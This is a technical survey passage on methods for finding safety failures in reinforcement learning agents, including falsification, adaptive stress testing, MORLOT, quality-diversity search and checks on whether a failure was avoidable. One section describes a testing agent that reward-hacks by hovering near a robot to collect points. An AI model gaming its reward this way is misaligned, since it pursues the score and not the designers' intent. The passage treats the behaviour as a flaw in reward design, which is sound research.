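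At a single moment, the robustness of "the distance is more than 5 metres" is the distance minus 5. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) defines it in general as the margin between a measured quantity and its limit. The word "always" means taking the smallest margin over time:

robustness = the minimum over all times t of (d(t) − 5),

where d(t) is the distance at time t. For "eventually", as in "eventually reach the destination", it is the largest margin instead. A positive value means the agent kept the rule, and a negative value means it broke it. Falsification is the search for an episode with a negative value. The car behind the lorry has a robustness of 10 − 5 = 5 metres.

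The five highway drives can now get new scores. The distances are assumptions, chosen to fit the descriptions.

| Drive | Return | Smallest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow and safe | −100 | 12 m | +7 |
| B: fast, wide gaps | +100 | 40 m | +35 |
| C: crash at step 95 | +95 | 0 m | −5 |
| D: near miss | +100 | 0.2 m | −4.8 |
| E: crash at step 20 | +20 | 0 m | −5 |

A search for the lowest robustness ranks C and E first, then D, A and B. B and D have the same return, but their robustness differs by almost 40 metres. If the first set of tests contains no crash, the search starts from D instead of A. Lin and colleagues observe that a very good agent's reward stays high in nearly every test, but distance still varies between those tests.

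D breaks the 5-metre rule without touching anything, so a tester who counts only collisions as failures still needs a separate collision check. C and E tie because distance can't fall below zero, so ranking crashes by severity would require another measure, such as speed at impact.

Falsification also works on reinforcement learning agents. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) searched for starting conditions and disturbances that made a policy break a temporal-logic rule, then used them in training. The rule replaced a hand-built reward for the adversary. In tests, the resulting policies broke the rule less often than policies trained without an adversary or against a neural network adversary.

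### The whole episode or its worst moment

The tester can itself be a reinforcement learning program. It controls part of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian or the car ahead, and earns a reward when the agent under test gets into danger. This reward is separate from the one that trained the agent, but it can mislead in the same way.

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, found an example when they tested a robot that carries parts around a factory. The robot's controller plans ahead using a prediction of how a nearby person will move, so it isn't a trained policy. The testing program controls the person's walking speed and direction. At each step, Huck and colleagues calculate a risk score:

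- A collision scores between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds of the person and the robot.
- If the robot is moving but hasn't touched the person, the score is e^(−d), where d is the distance in metres. This is 0.61 at half a metre and 0.05 at three metres.
- Otherwise the score is zero.

One version of the tester received the score at every step, so the scores added up. The other received only the highest score of the episode, at the end. Huck and colleagues tried three starting positions and three laser scanner settings, with three repetitions of up to 20,000 episodes each. The version that received only the highest score found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the version that summed the scores did so in 19.

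The summed version suffered from reward hacking, where the program earns a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't intend. Ignoring discounting, a person who stays half a metre from the moving robot for 165 steps gets 100 points, the same as for the mildest collision. A collision ends the episode, so staying close can earn more points than colliding. Robustness avoids this problem because it uses only the worst moment.

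### Several rules at once

A car must usually obey more than one rule. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls "always obey rule 1 and rule 2" a conjunctive safety property. Its robustness is the smaller of the two rules' margins, taken at the moment when that value is lowest. In one example, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) applies the same idea to a vehicle on a track, using the smallest of its distance to the track edge and its margins for speed and turning rate.

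Many rules are conditional, such as "if the gap is under 20 metres, drive below 25 metres per second". The car obeys this rule if either the gap is large enough or the speed is low enough, so the robustness at each moment is the larger of the two margins. With a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second, the margins are +10 and −5, so the robustness is +10 and the car obeys the rule. With a gap of 15 metres at the same speed, both margins are −5, so the robustness is −5 and the car breaks the rule.

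Taking the minimum margin can hide progress toward breaking one rule when the margin for another is smaller. Suppose a car must stay in its lane and at least 5 metres from other vehicles. The lane is narrow, so the lane margin is always small.

| Test | Distance margin | Lane margin | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 | 30.3 |
| Q | 2 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| R | 40 m | −0.1 m | −0.1 | 39.9 |

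Q came much closer to breaking the distance rule than P, but both have the same minimum. The sum distinguishes the two tests, but it ranks R as the safest test even though the car left its lane in R.

Scaling the margins helps with the minimum. If the tester divides the distance margin by 50 and the lane margin by 1.5, the minimum becomes 0.20 for P, 0.04 for Q and −0.07 for R, which is a sensible order. The scaled sums are 0.80, 0.24 and 0.73, so R still looks much safer than Q by the sum. Larger weights for the lane rule would fix this example, but the tester would have to choose them before knowing which rules the agent tends to break.

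Many-objective search keeps a separate score for each rule instead of combining the margins, and it preserves the best test for each rule. It keeps Q because Q is closest to breaking the distance rule, and R because R broke the lane rule. MOSA, the selection method in STARLA, works this way. Once a test breaks a rule, MOSA stores the test and concentrates on the rules that no test has broken yet.

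### Safety costs

Some environments already record safety separately from reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward and a cost at each step, and training aims to maximize reward while keeping the total cost within a limit. In the running tasks in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a robot earns reward for its velocity and for staying upright, and loses some for effort. It also incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit, and its total cost for an episode should stay within 25.

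These tasks reward speed but count going too fast as a violation, so they closely resemble the highway example. The following made-up figures use a speed limit of 2 metres per second and episodes of 1,000 steps at constant speed.

| Speed | Reward for velocity | Cost | Speed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1,000 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 1.9 m/s | 1,900 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 3.0 m/s | 3,000 | 1,000 | −1.0 |

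A search for low return picks the slowest robot, while a search for high cost picks the one that breaks the speed limit. Unlike the speed margin, cost can't distinguish a robot just below the limit from one running at half that speed. Cost can still rank some passing episodes, because an episode with 20 steps above the limit passes when the allowance is 25.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows the same difference in training. An agent had to avoid pillars without observing how wide they were. When trained with a penalty that began some distance from the pillar, it kept 47.9 millimetres of clearance, compared with 9.6 millimetres when trained without that penalty. The agent had learned to keep a fixed distance from the pillar's centre. If the pillar's radius grew by 15 millimetres and the agent kept the same path, it would still have about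 33 millimetres of clearance if trained with the penalty, but would hit the pillar if trained without it.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes another constrained task, driving in a circle very fast without crossing a boundary. Tasks like these would suit a direct comparison between return and a safety measure. A tester could run the same search on the same agent three times, guided first by low return, then by high cost, then by a small safety margin, and count the violations each run finds.

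Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and random testing on the same three agents, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search objective, because the fuzzers also differ in how they create tests and how fast they run. Kang and colleagues associate MDPFuzz's strong results with the large number of tests it can run, so those results can't be credited to its objective.

### Adding the likelihood of the disturbance

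A collision that requires three strange events in a row may matter less than one that requires only a lorry to brake. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the goal as maximising the probability of an episode, on the condition that it ends in failure.

The testing program chooses a disturbance at each step, and a model of the environment gives its probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. In practice, the program adds their logarithms, which produces the same ranking. An episode without a failure also gets a penalty. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes this penalty as a constant α, plus an optional term β × f(s) that ranks episodes without a failure. *Adaptive Stress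 Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) ranks these episodes by the system's distance from a failure.

The table scores four invented runs with three disturbances each, using α = 100 and β = 10 per metre.

| Outcome | Probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −3.9 | 0 | −3.9 |
| Crash | 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | −9.9 | 0 | −9.9 |
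| Miss by 0.2 m | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | −0.8 | 102 | −102.8 |
| Miss by 2 m | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | −0.8 | 120 | −120.8 |

The testing program tries to maximise the score, so it ranks the more likely crash first, then the less likely one, then the near miss. Until it finds a crash, the distance term guides it from the last run towards the third. The score doesn't include the agent's own return.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The tests found several categories of near mid-air collisions, and the results contributed to the case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than a tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

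The ranking depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If the model assigns too low a probability to lorries braking hard, the search will rank crashes involving hard braking below less realistic ones.

### MORLOT and the switched-off sensors

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents MORLOT, a tool that combines distance from breaking a rule, many-objective search and a tester that learns. The paper applies it to TransFuser, a neural network that drives in the CARLA simulator. TransFuser learned by imitation, so only the tester used a reward in this experiment.

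At each step of the drive, MORLOT can slightly adjust the steering or throttle of the car ahead, the movement of a pedestrian, the weather or the light. Its goal is to make the driving agent break six requirements: stay in the lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects such as signs, reach the destination in time, and obey traffic lights.

For the first five requirements, the tester receives a reward of 1 divided by the relevant distance, or 1,000,000 for a violation. The reward therefore rises from 2 to 10 as the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1. For traffic lights, the tester receives a reward only when the car breaks the rule. MORLOT keeps a separate table of Q-values for each requirement. It chooses the next change using the table for the unbroken requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step, assuming that this requirement is closest to a violation.

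Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random testing, MOSA and FITEST, a variant of MOSA. They tested on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, with ten runs of four hours each. MORLOT made TransFuser hit another vehicle in all ten runs on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two on the right turn. The other methods never did. MORLOT also made TransFuser break significantly more of the requirements overall.

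Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and found that the comparison had been unfair to random testing. With the code's default setting for detecting collisions, random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance reached zero. In many collisions, the simulator's sensors registered contact while the calculated distance was still slightly above zero, so random testing didn't count them. MORLOT wasn't affected, because its code set the distance to the violation threshold whenever a sensor registered contact.

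Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times per road, including random testing with both settings. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random testing did not differ significantly from MORLOT in how many requirements it broke or how quickly it broke them. On the left turn, it caused an average of 9.2 collisions with the vehicle ahead, compared with zero when it relied on distance alone. MORLOT's original advantage on that requirement therefore came from how collisions were measured. A tester who uses distance to guide the search should check that the oracle counts a real collision as one.

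### Why the distances didn't help MORLOT

Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons for MORLOT's weak performance. The first is that it stored Q-values in a table and treated almost every combination of positions and speeds as a new state, so it seldom returned to a state it had learned about.

The second reason is that the rewards for two requirements were defective. Fixed objects such as signs were often fairly close to the car, which gave the requirement not to hit them an average reward of 6.8, the third highest. After MORLOT had broken the easier requirements, it therefore chose the table for fixed objects and spent the rest of its time trying to cause a collision, but TransFuser never hit a fixed object. The reward for missing the destination started high and fell as the car moved forward, almost regardless of what the tester did, so the tester couldn't learn which of its changes mattered.

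Keeping the objectives separate prevented one from cancelling another, but MORLOT still compared their rewards to decide what to do next. A short distance to a sign beside the road doesn't mean the same as a short distance to a car in the same lane.

In a second experiment, Giamattei and colleagues used only the distance to the vehicle ahead and replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that can generalise between similar states. They again ran each method 20 times for four hours on each road.

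| Road | Distance to the vehicle ahead under DQN | Collisions compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | About the same as random testing | About twice as many |
| Left turn | Fell over time | Fewer |
| Right turn | Fell over time | About twice as many |

All three differences in collisions were statistically significant. The new tester was better on two roads, but a shorter distance went together with more collisions only on the right turn. On the left turn, the tester learned to steer the other car closer to TransFuser, but this rarely led to a crash. Under random testing, the other car mostly went straight until it hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked the lane, and TransFuser ran into it.

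The reward for a collision was 1,000,000, while closeness earned at most about 100 per step. But collisions were rare, and Giamattei and colleagues conclude that the program favoured the immediate reward for closeness. They suggest using the probability of a collision instead, calculated from the speeds and positions of everyone involved. Two cars driving side by side are close but may be unlikely to collide.

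### Closeness and fault

A small distance also doesn't show who caused the danger. If another driver swerves into the car's path, the distance falls to zero even if the car did everything right. Li and colleagues collected studies that assigned responsibility for the crashes found by automatic testing tools:

| Source of the crashes | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
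| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Random starting positions in CARLA | 104 | 25 (24%) |

In another study, the surrounding vehicles had random starting positions and constant speeds, and they were responsible for all 1,109 crashes. A raw crash count can therefore consist mostly of crashes caused by other vehicles. The figures come from different simulators and driving systems, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

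Huck and colleagues' oracle didn't count a collision if the person walked into the robot while it was standing still or ran into it from behind. Li and colleagues prefer tests in which the other vehicles have priority, so that the tested car is responsible for giving way. Crashes that no driver could avoid require a separate check.

Li and colleagues raise a further problem for any search that makes tests steadily harder. They tested eight driving systems on merging, changing lanes and crossing junctions. In each test, one vehicle approached the point where the paths met, and another stood further along the road. The test gets easier as the distance to either vehicle increases, so a consistent driving system that passes a hard version should pass all the easier ones.

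Five of the eight systems sometimes passed a hard test but failed an easier one by driving unsafely. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of the tests in the affected scenarios. The five included all four systems that use a single neural network from sensors to driving. A search that keeps reducing the distances moves away from these failures, so some random tests remain useful. Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found that a system could pass one test and fail another when the only change was to rotate the vehicles' positions on the map. Any score based on the starting distances and speeds would be the same for both tests.

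### Writing the rules

Someone has to write each safety rule and choose its limit. The 5 metres in the example may be too little at 30 metres per second and too much in a car park. Checking a rule also requires data, such as the exact positions of other vehicles, which a simulator can supply more easily than a camera. A search guided by distance to other cars does not favour a test in which the car runs a stop sign at an empty junction.

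Adding a rule for the stop sign doesn't help much if its score is only pass or fail. MORLOT's reward for traffic-light violations was pass or fail because CARLA reported only whether the car had broken the rule. In the replication, MORLOT averaged 1.25 of these violations per run on the right turn, compared with 1.20 for random testing.

A tester can often find a continuous quantity behind such a rule. For a stop sign, the tester can measure how far before the line the car stops. The lowest speed near the line is a poor choice because it is zero for every car that stops. A car that stops 20 centimetres before the line came closer to breaking the rule than one that stops 3 metres before it. The search would keep the 20-centimetre test and try a wetter road or a slightly higher approach speed, which might make the car overrun the line.

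## Searching for different failures and for avoidable ones

A search that keeps varying its most dangerous test tends to find the same failure many times. If a car overruns a stop line at 50 kilometres per hour on a wet road, it will probably also do so at 51 and 52, and a developer learns little from the extra failures. The search may also make the road so slippery that no driver could stop. Searching for a small safety margin or a high predicted fault probability doesn't prevent either problem.

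### One test for each kind of behaviour

Quality diversity is a family of search methods that look for many good solutions that behave differently. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) adapted it to testing agents in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. Each test x has a quality f(x) and a behaviour b(x), a short list of numbers that describes what the agent did. For each behaviour, the search looks for the test with the best f(x).

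MAP-Elites, a widely used version, divides the possible behaviours into a grid:

1. Run random tests and assign each one to the cell that matches the agent's behaviour.
2. If the cell is empty, keep the test. Otherwise keep whichever of the two tests has the better quality.
3. Pick tests from the grid, change them slightly and run the agent on the new tests.
4. Return to step 2 until the testing budget runs out.

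Mazouni and colleagues count a lower return as higher quality. The example below does the same, using the highway reward from earlier. Its grid has three ranges of average speed and two lanes.

| Test | Average speed | Lane | Outcome | Return | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 mph | Right | Safe | −100 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | 70 mph | Left | Safe | +100 | Fills an empty cell |
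| 3 | 90 mph | Left | Crash at step 95 | +95 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4 | 30 mph | Right | Safe | −100 | None, ties with test 1 |
| 5 | 90 mph | Left | Near miss | +100 | None, test 3 is lower |
| 6 | 70 mph | Left | Crash at step 20 | +20 | Replaces test 2 |

After six tests, the grid contains:

| | Under 60 mph | 60 to 80 mph | Over 80 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | Empty | Test 6, crash, +20 | Test 3, crash, +95 |
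| Right lane | Test 1, safe, −100 | Empty | Empty |

An ordinary search for low return would rank tests 1 and 4 highest as parents and test 3 near the bottom. In the grid, the slow drives share one cell. If the search picks an occupied cell at random, it varies the fast crash a third of the time.

### When the grid loses a high-reward crash

Suppose a seventh test produces a safe drive in the left lane, with 90 steps at 90 miles per hour and ten steps at 40 behind a lorry. Its average speed is 85 and its return is +80. It belongs in the same cell as the crash in test 3 and has a lower return, so it replaces the crash.

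The grid stops a fast crash from competing with drives in other cells, but tests in the same cell still compete on return. A safe drive with k slow steps returns 100 − 2k. A car that stays fast until it crashes at step s returns s. The safe drive replaces the crash if

k > (100 − s) / 2.

A safe drive needs only three slow steps to displace a crash at step 95, but at least 41 to displace a crash at step 20. The grid is therefore most likely to lose late crashes, which have the highest returns.

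A different axis would keep test 3. If the tester replaced average speed with the share of steps above 60 miles per hour, and the top cell began at 98 per cent, every safe drive in that cell would return at least +96. The crash returned +95, so it would stay in the cell. The axes need to separate episodes by the behaviour that the agent is rewarded for.

Choosing the grid's axes is harder when the tester doesn't know which behaviour the reward overlooks. Suppose a car is rewarded for arriving early, so it earns more by driving through a stop sign. On a grid of speed and lane, this drive may share a cell with one in which the car stops at the sign and arrives slightly later. The grid keeps the lawful drive because its return is lower, and discards the violation. Adding speed at the stop line as an axis would separate the two, but a tester who thinks of that axis could also write a rule to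 detect stop sign violations.

A tester can save every failure in a separate list to keep a record of those that get replaced, but the search will still stop varying them. Using a safety margin as the quality measure fixes both problems for collisions, because a crash then ranks above any safe drive in its cell.

### What the grid found

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random testing, MDPFuzz and Novelty Search. Novelty Search favours tests whose behaviour differs from that of earlier tests and ignores quality, so a misleading reward can't affect it. The researchers gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every run ten times. The grid had 50 by 50 cells. The table gives the number of faults relative to random testing.

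| Task | Axes of the grid | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | About the same |
| Bipedal Walker | Distance to the goal and angle of the body, averaged over the episode | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | Steps to collect the passenger and steps to deliver them | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

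MDPFuzz is a weak baseline, since Mazouni and Gotlieb found in their replication that its coverage model didn't help it find more faults. Random testing is a better one, and MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty Search did well on two of them without using return, so a search doesn't have to target low return to make gains of this size.

Finding more faults didn't always mean finding more kinds of fault. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found faults in 189 per cent more cells than random testing, nearly in proportion to the extra faults. On Bipedal Walker it found 30 per cent more faults than random testing, but the number of cells containing a fault didn't differ significantly, so by this measure the extra faults were mostly repeats.

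Measured diversity also depends on the axes used. On Lunar Lander, the failures filled many more cells than under random testing, but the final states of the failed episodes were up to 30 per cent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander first touched the ground in different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. A developer might count these failures as one fault or several.

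They also tried four pairs of axes on Bipedal Walker. MAP-Elites found 11.5 to 30 per cent more faults than random testing, depending on the pair, while Novelty Search found anywhere from 20 per cent fewer to 90 per cent more. MAP-Elites is therefore safer for a tester who can't judge in advance which axes matter.

The low-return objective suited these tasks because their standard rewards penalise most of the failures. None of the three tasks tests whether a grid keeps a crash that earns a high return. The agents also failed often enough to fill a grid with faults. The agents in the earlier comparison by Lin and colleagues rarely failed. Mountain Car was the only task in that comparison where quality diversity found a first failure in fewer tests than random testing did.

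*Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, an extended 2026 journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, covers tests whose outcome varies from run to run. It uses that variation to define a general set of behaviours, so the tester doesn't need to design axes for each task. The article concludes that quality diversity finds more varied faults without significantly reducing their number, whereas the 2024 paper reported increases in both variety and number.

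### Tests that no agent could pass

A test is solvable if at least one sequence of actions gets the agent through the episode without a failure. A search for closeness isn't limited to solvable tests. Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and can't change lanes. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. The best possible driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared and needs 56 metres to stop, while the agent brakes at only 5 and needs 90.

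| Starting gap | Best possible driver | Agent | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Stops with 44 m to spare | Stops with 10 m to spare | Pass |
| 80 m | Stops with 24 m to spare | Hits the lorry at 10 m/s | Avoidable failure |
| 50 m | Hits the lorry at 10 m/s | Hits the lorry at 20 m/s | Unsolvable |
| 1 m | Hits the lorry at 29.7 m/s | Hits the lorry at 29.8 m/s | Unsolvable |

Only gaps between 56 and 90 metres reveal that the agent brakes too gently. A search for the smallest distance starts from the 100-metre test and shortens the gap, which helps until the gap falls below 56 metres. The last three tests all score zero, so their scores don't show which are unsolvable. Slight changes to the 1-metre test also end in a crash, so the search accumulates such tests. If the tester breaks the tie by speed at impact, the 1-metre test ranks highest.

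When the outcome depends partly on chance, a yes-or-no definition is too simple. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, compare the agent with the best possible policy. A starting state s reveals a fault in policy π if

P(π, s) > P*(s),

where P(π, s) is the agent's probability of failure from s and P*(s) is the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If an agent crashes on 30 per cent of runs on an icy bend and no policy could do better, those crashes are not a fault in the agent.

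Calculating P*(s) requires the best policy, which the tester usually doesn't have. Trying every sequence of actions isn't feasible either, because a highway drive with four possible actions at each of 100 steps has about 10^60 sequences. Kang, Betten and their colleagues therefore run other policies on the same test. This takes one more episode per policy, but training the other policies may take days. If one of them passes, the test is solvable, but if they all fail, a better policy might still pass.

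### Finding a solution before testing

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Tappler and colleagues, reverses the order. The method first finds a successful run and then tests the agent at dangerous points along it. To find the run, it uses depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as possible before trying another:

1. Try an action and move to the next state.
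2. If that state is unsafe, go back and try a different action.
3. If every action from a state leads to failure, abandon the state and go back one step further.
4. Stop at the goal and keep the successful route.

The researchers call a state bad if every policy will eventually fail from it. A boundary state isn't bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. The search identifies boundary states as the points on the successful route where it had to backtrack.

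In the paper's example, the search visits states 0 to 10. From state 1, one action leads into states 2 to 5, all dead ends, so the search returns and takes the other action to state 6. From state 7, it reaches dead ends at states 8 and 9, returns to state 7, and then finds the goal at state 10. The successful route is 0, 1, 6, 7, 10, and the boundary states are 1 and 7.

To test the agent, the tester replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then lets the agent take over. The rest of the recorded route shows that success was still possible. In a larger set of tests, the agent also takes over a few steps earlier or later on the same route. A third set uses every possible sequence for the last k actions before the boundary, which makes 25 tests per boundary state for five actions and k = 2. These sequences leave the known route, so some may put the agent in a position it can't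 escape. The method discards a test if the replayed actions keep ending the episode, but keeps it if they only make failure unavoidable.

### Super Mario at the edge

Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. The agents differed in which moves they could use. Each test ran for 40 steps after the handover, and the researchers repeated it ten times.

The agent with the most moves failed in about 38 per cent of the runs from boundary states, compared with 10 per cent for the agent that could only run fast or jump to the right. All the agents had the moves needed to follow the recorded route. Handing control to the agent slightly before or after the boundary also exposed failures that did not occur from the exact boundary states.

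These percentages describe dangerous moments that the search selected, so they don't estimate how often the agents fail in ordinary play. The search selects those moments without using reward. It checks only whether a run reached the goal or became unsafe, and a failure counts even if the agent had a high score.

The researchers also compared safety with reward. Across agents at four stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and average reward was −0.7, so agents with more reward tended to fail less. One exception was that, among the agents with little training, the safest earned the least reward. Because the correlation compares averages for whole agents, it can't show whether a single agent's failures have lower returns than its safe episodes.

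The search took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster. It takes longer when actions have random results, because the search must repeat each one to see what can happen. To observe an outcome of probability p with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this is 22 repetitions, or 88 tries per state with four actions. For p = 0.01, it is 230. The confidence applies to one outcome in one state, so a search through hundreds of states will probably still miss some.

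A single route may also avoid the situations that matter. A search could reach the end of the highway at 25 miles per hour without having to backtrack, so it would record no boundary states. The agent normally drives at 90, so the tester would need a successful route at that speed, perhaps from a human driver.

### Comparing a test with a harder version

Eniser and colleagues check whether a failure was avoidable without searching for a safe sequence of actions. Suppose the agent gets past two lorries safely but crashes when the tester removes one. The crash was avoidable, because the agent could have repeated the actions that worked with both lorries on the road.

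The researchers call the easier test a relaxation of the harder one. Test t relaxes test s if, for any policy on s, some policy on t succeeds at least whenever the first one does, given the same random numbers. The best possible failure rate on t therefore can't be higher than on s. If the agent fails more often on t than on s, then

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t),

so a better policy exists for t. Eniser and colleagues use this in two ways. After a failure, they try up to 500 harder versions and look for one that the agent passes. After a pass, they try up to 500 easier versions and look for one that it fails.

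Their highway has two lanes, and the other cars stay in their lanes at constant speeds. Removing a car ahead of the agent makes a test easier. Lowering the ground makes a Lunar Lander test easier by giving the lander more time, and smoothing the terrain makes a Bipedal Walker test easier.

Highway was simple enough for the avoidable failures to be calculated. With the random numbers fixed, there were on average 79.8 avoidable failures per run, and the comparison with harder versions identified 71.2 of them, or 89 per cent. On Lunar Lander, a separate search showed that at least half of the recorded failures were unavoidable, so a raw failure count would have overstated the agent's faults. The tests there started after up to 25 random or partly random actions, which may often have left the lander in a position where it could no longer avoid failure.

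The comparison can miss avoidable failures. If an agent crashes on the easy version and on all 500 harder ones, the tester has no successful run to compare with, even if any competent driver would have avoided the crashes.

It can also be wrong if the easier version isn't easier. Removing a car from Eniser and colleagues' highway makes the task easier because the other cars don't react. In a more realistic simulator, removing a slow lorry may let the traffic behind it speed up, making the task harder. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) derives pairs of easier and harder versions automatically, but only for classical planning, where a formal description of the task is available.

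### Near copies among avoidable failures

Eniser and colleagues also limited duplicates, using a simpler method than a grid. They added a state to their test pool only if it was at least a minimum distance from every state already there. When they removed this rule on Lunar Lander, they found 336 avoidable failures instead of 59, but the average distance between failures fell from 1.8 to 1.1, and some were almost identical. The rule also slows the search, so not all of the extra failures were near copies.

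Betten and colleagues instead examine a grid inspired by quality diversity, which sorts tests by general descriptors to keep a reusable test suite varied.

### When the comparison uses reward

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the relaxation method that brings back the problem with reward, because it compares returns instead of failures. It flags the easier test if the agent earns less reward on it than on the harder one in every repeated run.

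Under the highway reward, an agent stuck behind two lorries might drive slowly and safely and get a return of −40. If one lorry is removed, the agent might speed up and crash at step 70, with a return of +70. The 2022 method flags this crash because the agent passed the harder test and failed the easier one, but the 2025 method doesn't flag it because the return went up.

The later version instead aims to find any situation where the agent performs below its potential and use it as a starting point for further training. Across six tasks, this training clearly reduced the number of such situations in two, reduced it slightly in two and gave mixed results in the other two. A tester looking for collisions should keep the comparison based on failures.

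### What each check costs

| Check | Cost | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of behaviours | Almost nothing per test, but someone usually has to choose the axes | The failure differs from the others on those axes |
| Another policy | One episode per failure, plus training | The test is solvable |
| Search for a solution | Minutes for Super Mario, much more with random outcomes | Success is possible from the points on that route |
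| Harder versions, fixed random numbers | Up to 500 episodes per failure | The failure was avoidable with those random numbers |
| Harder versions, failure probabilities | Up to 25,050 episodes per test | A policy with a lower failure rate exists |

The last figure follows from Eniser and colleagues' settings, which use 50 runs to estimate the failure rate of the original test and 50 for each of 500 harder versions. The rates are estimates, so a small difference between two of them could be due to chance. The check that takes less computation is usually good enough. On Lunar Lander, 98 per cent of the failures it identified also passed the comparison of failure probabilities.

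Sorting failures before checking them saves most of the work. If a search finds 1,000 failures in 40 cells of a grid, comparing every failure with harder versions could take 500,000 episodes, while checking one per cell takes at most 20,000. If the check doesn't confirm a failure, the tester should try another from the same cell, since a car that starts 50 metres from the lorry and one that starts 80 metres away may crash in similar ways.
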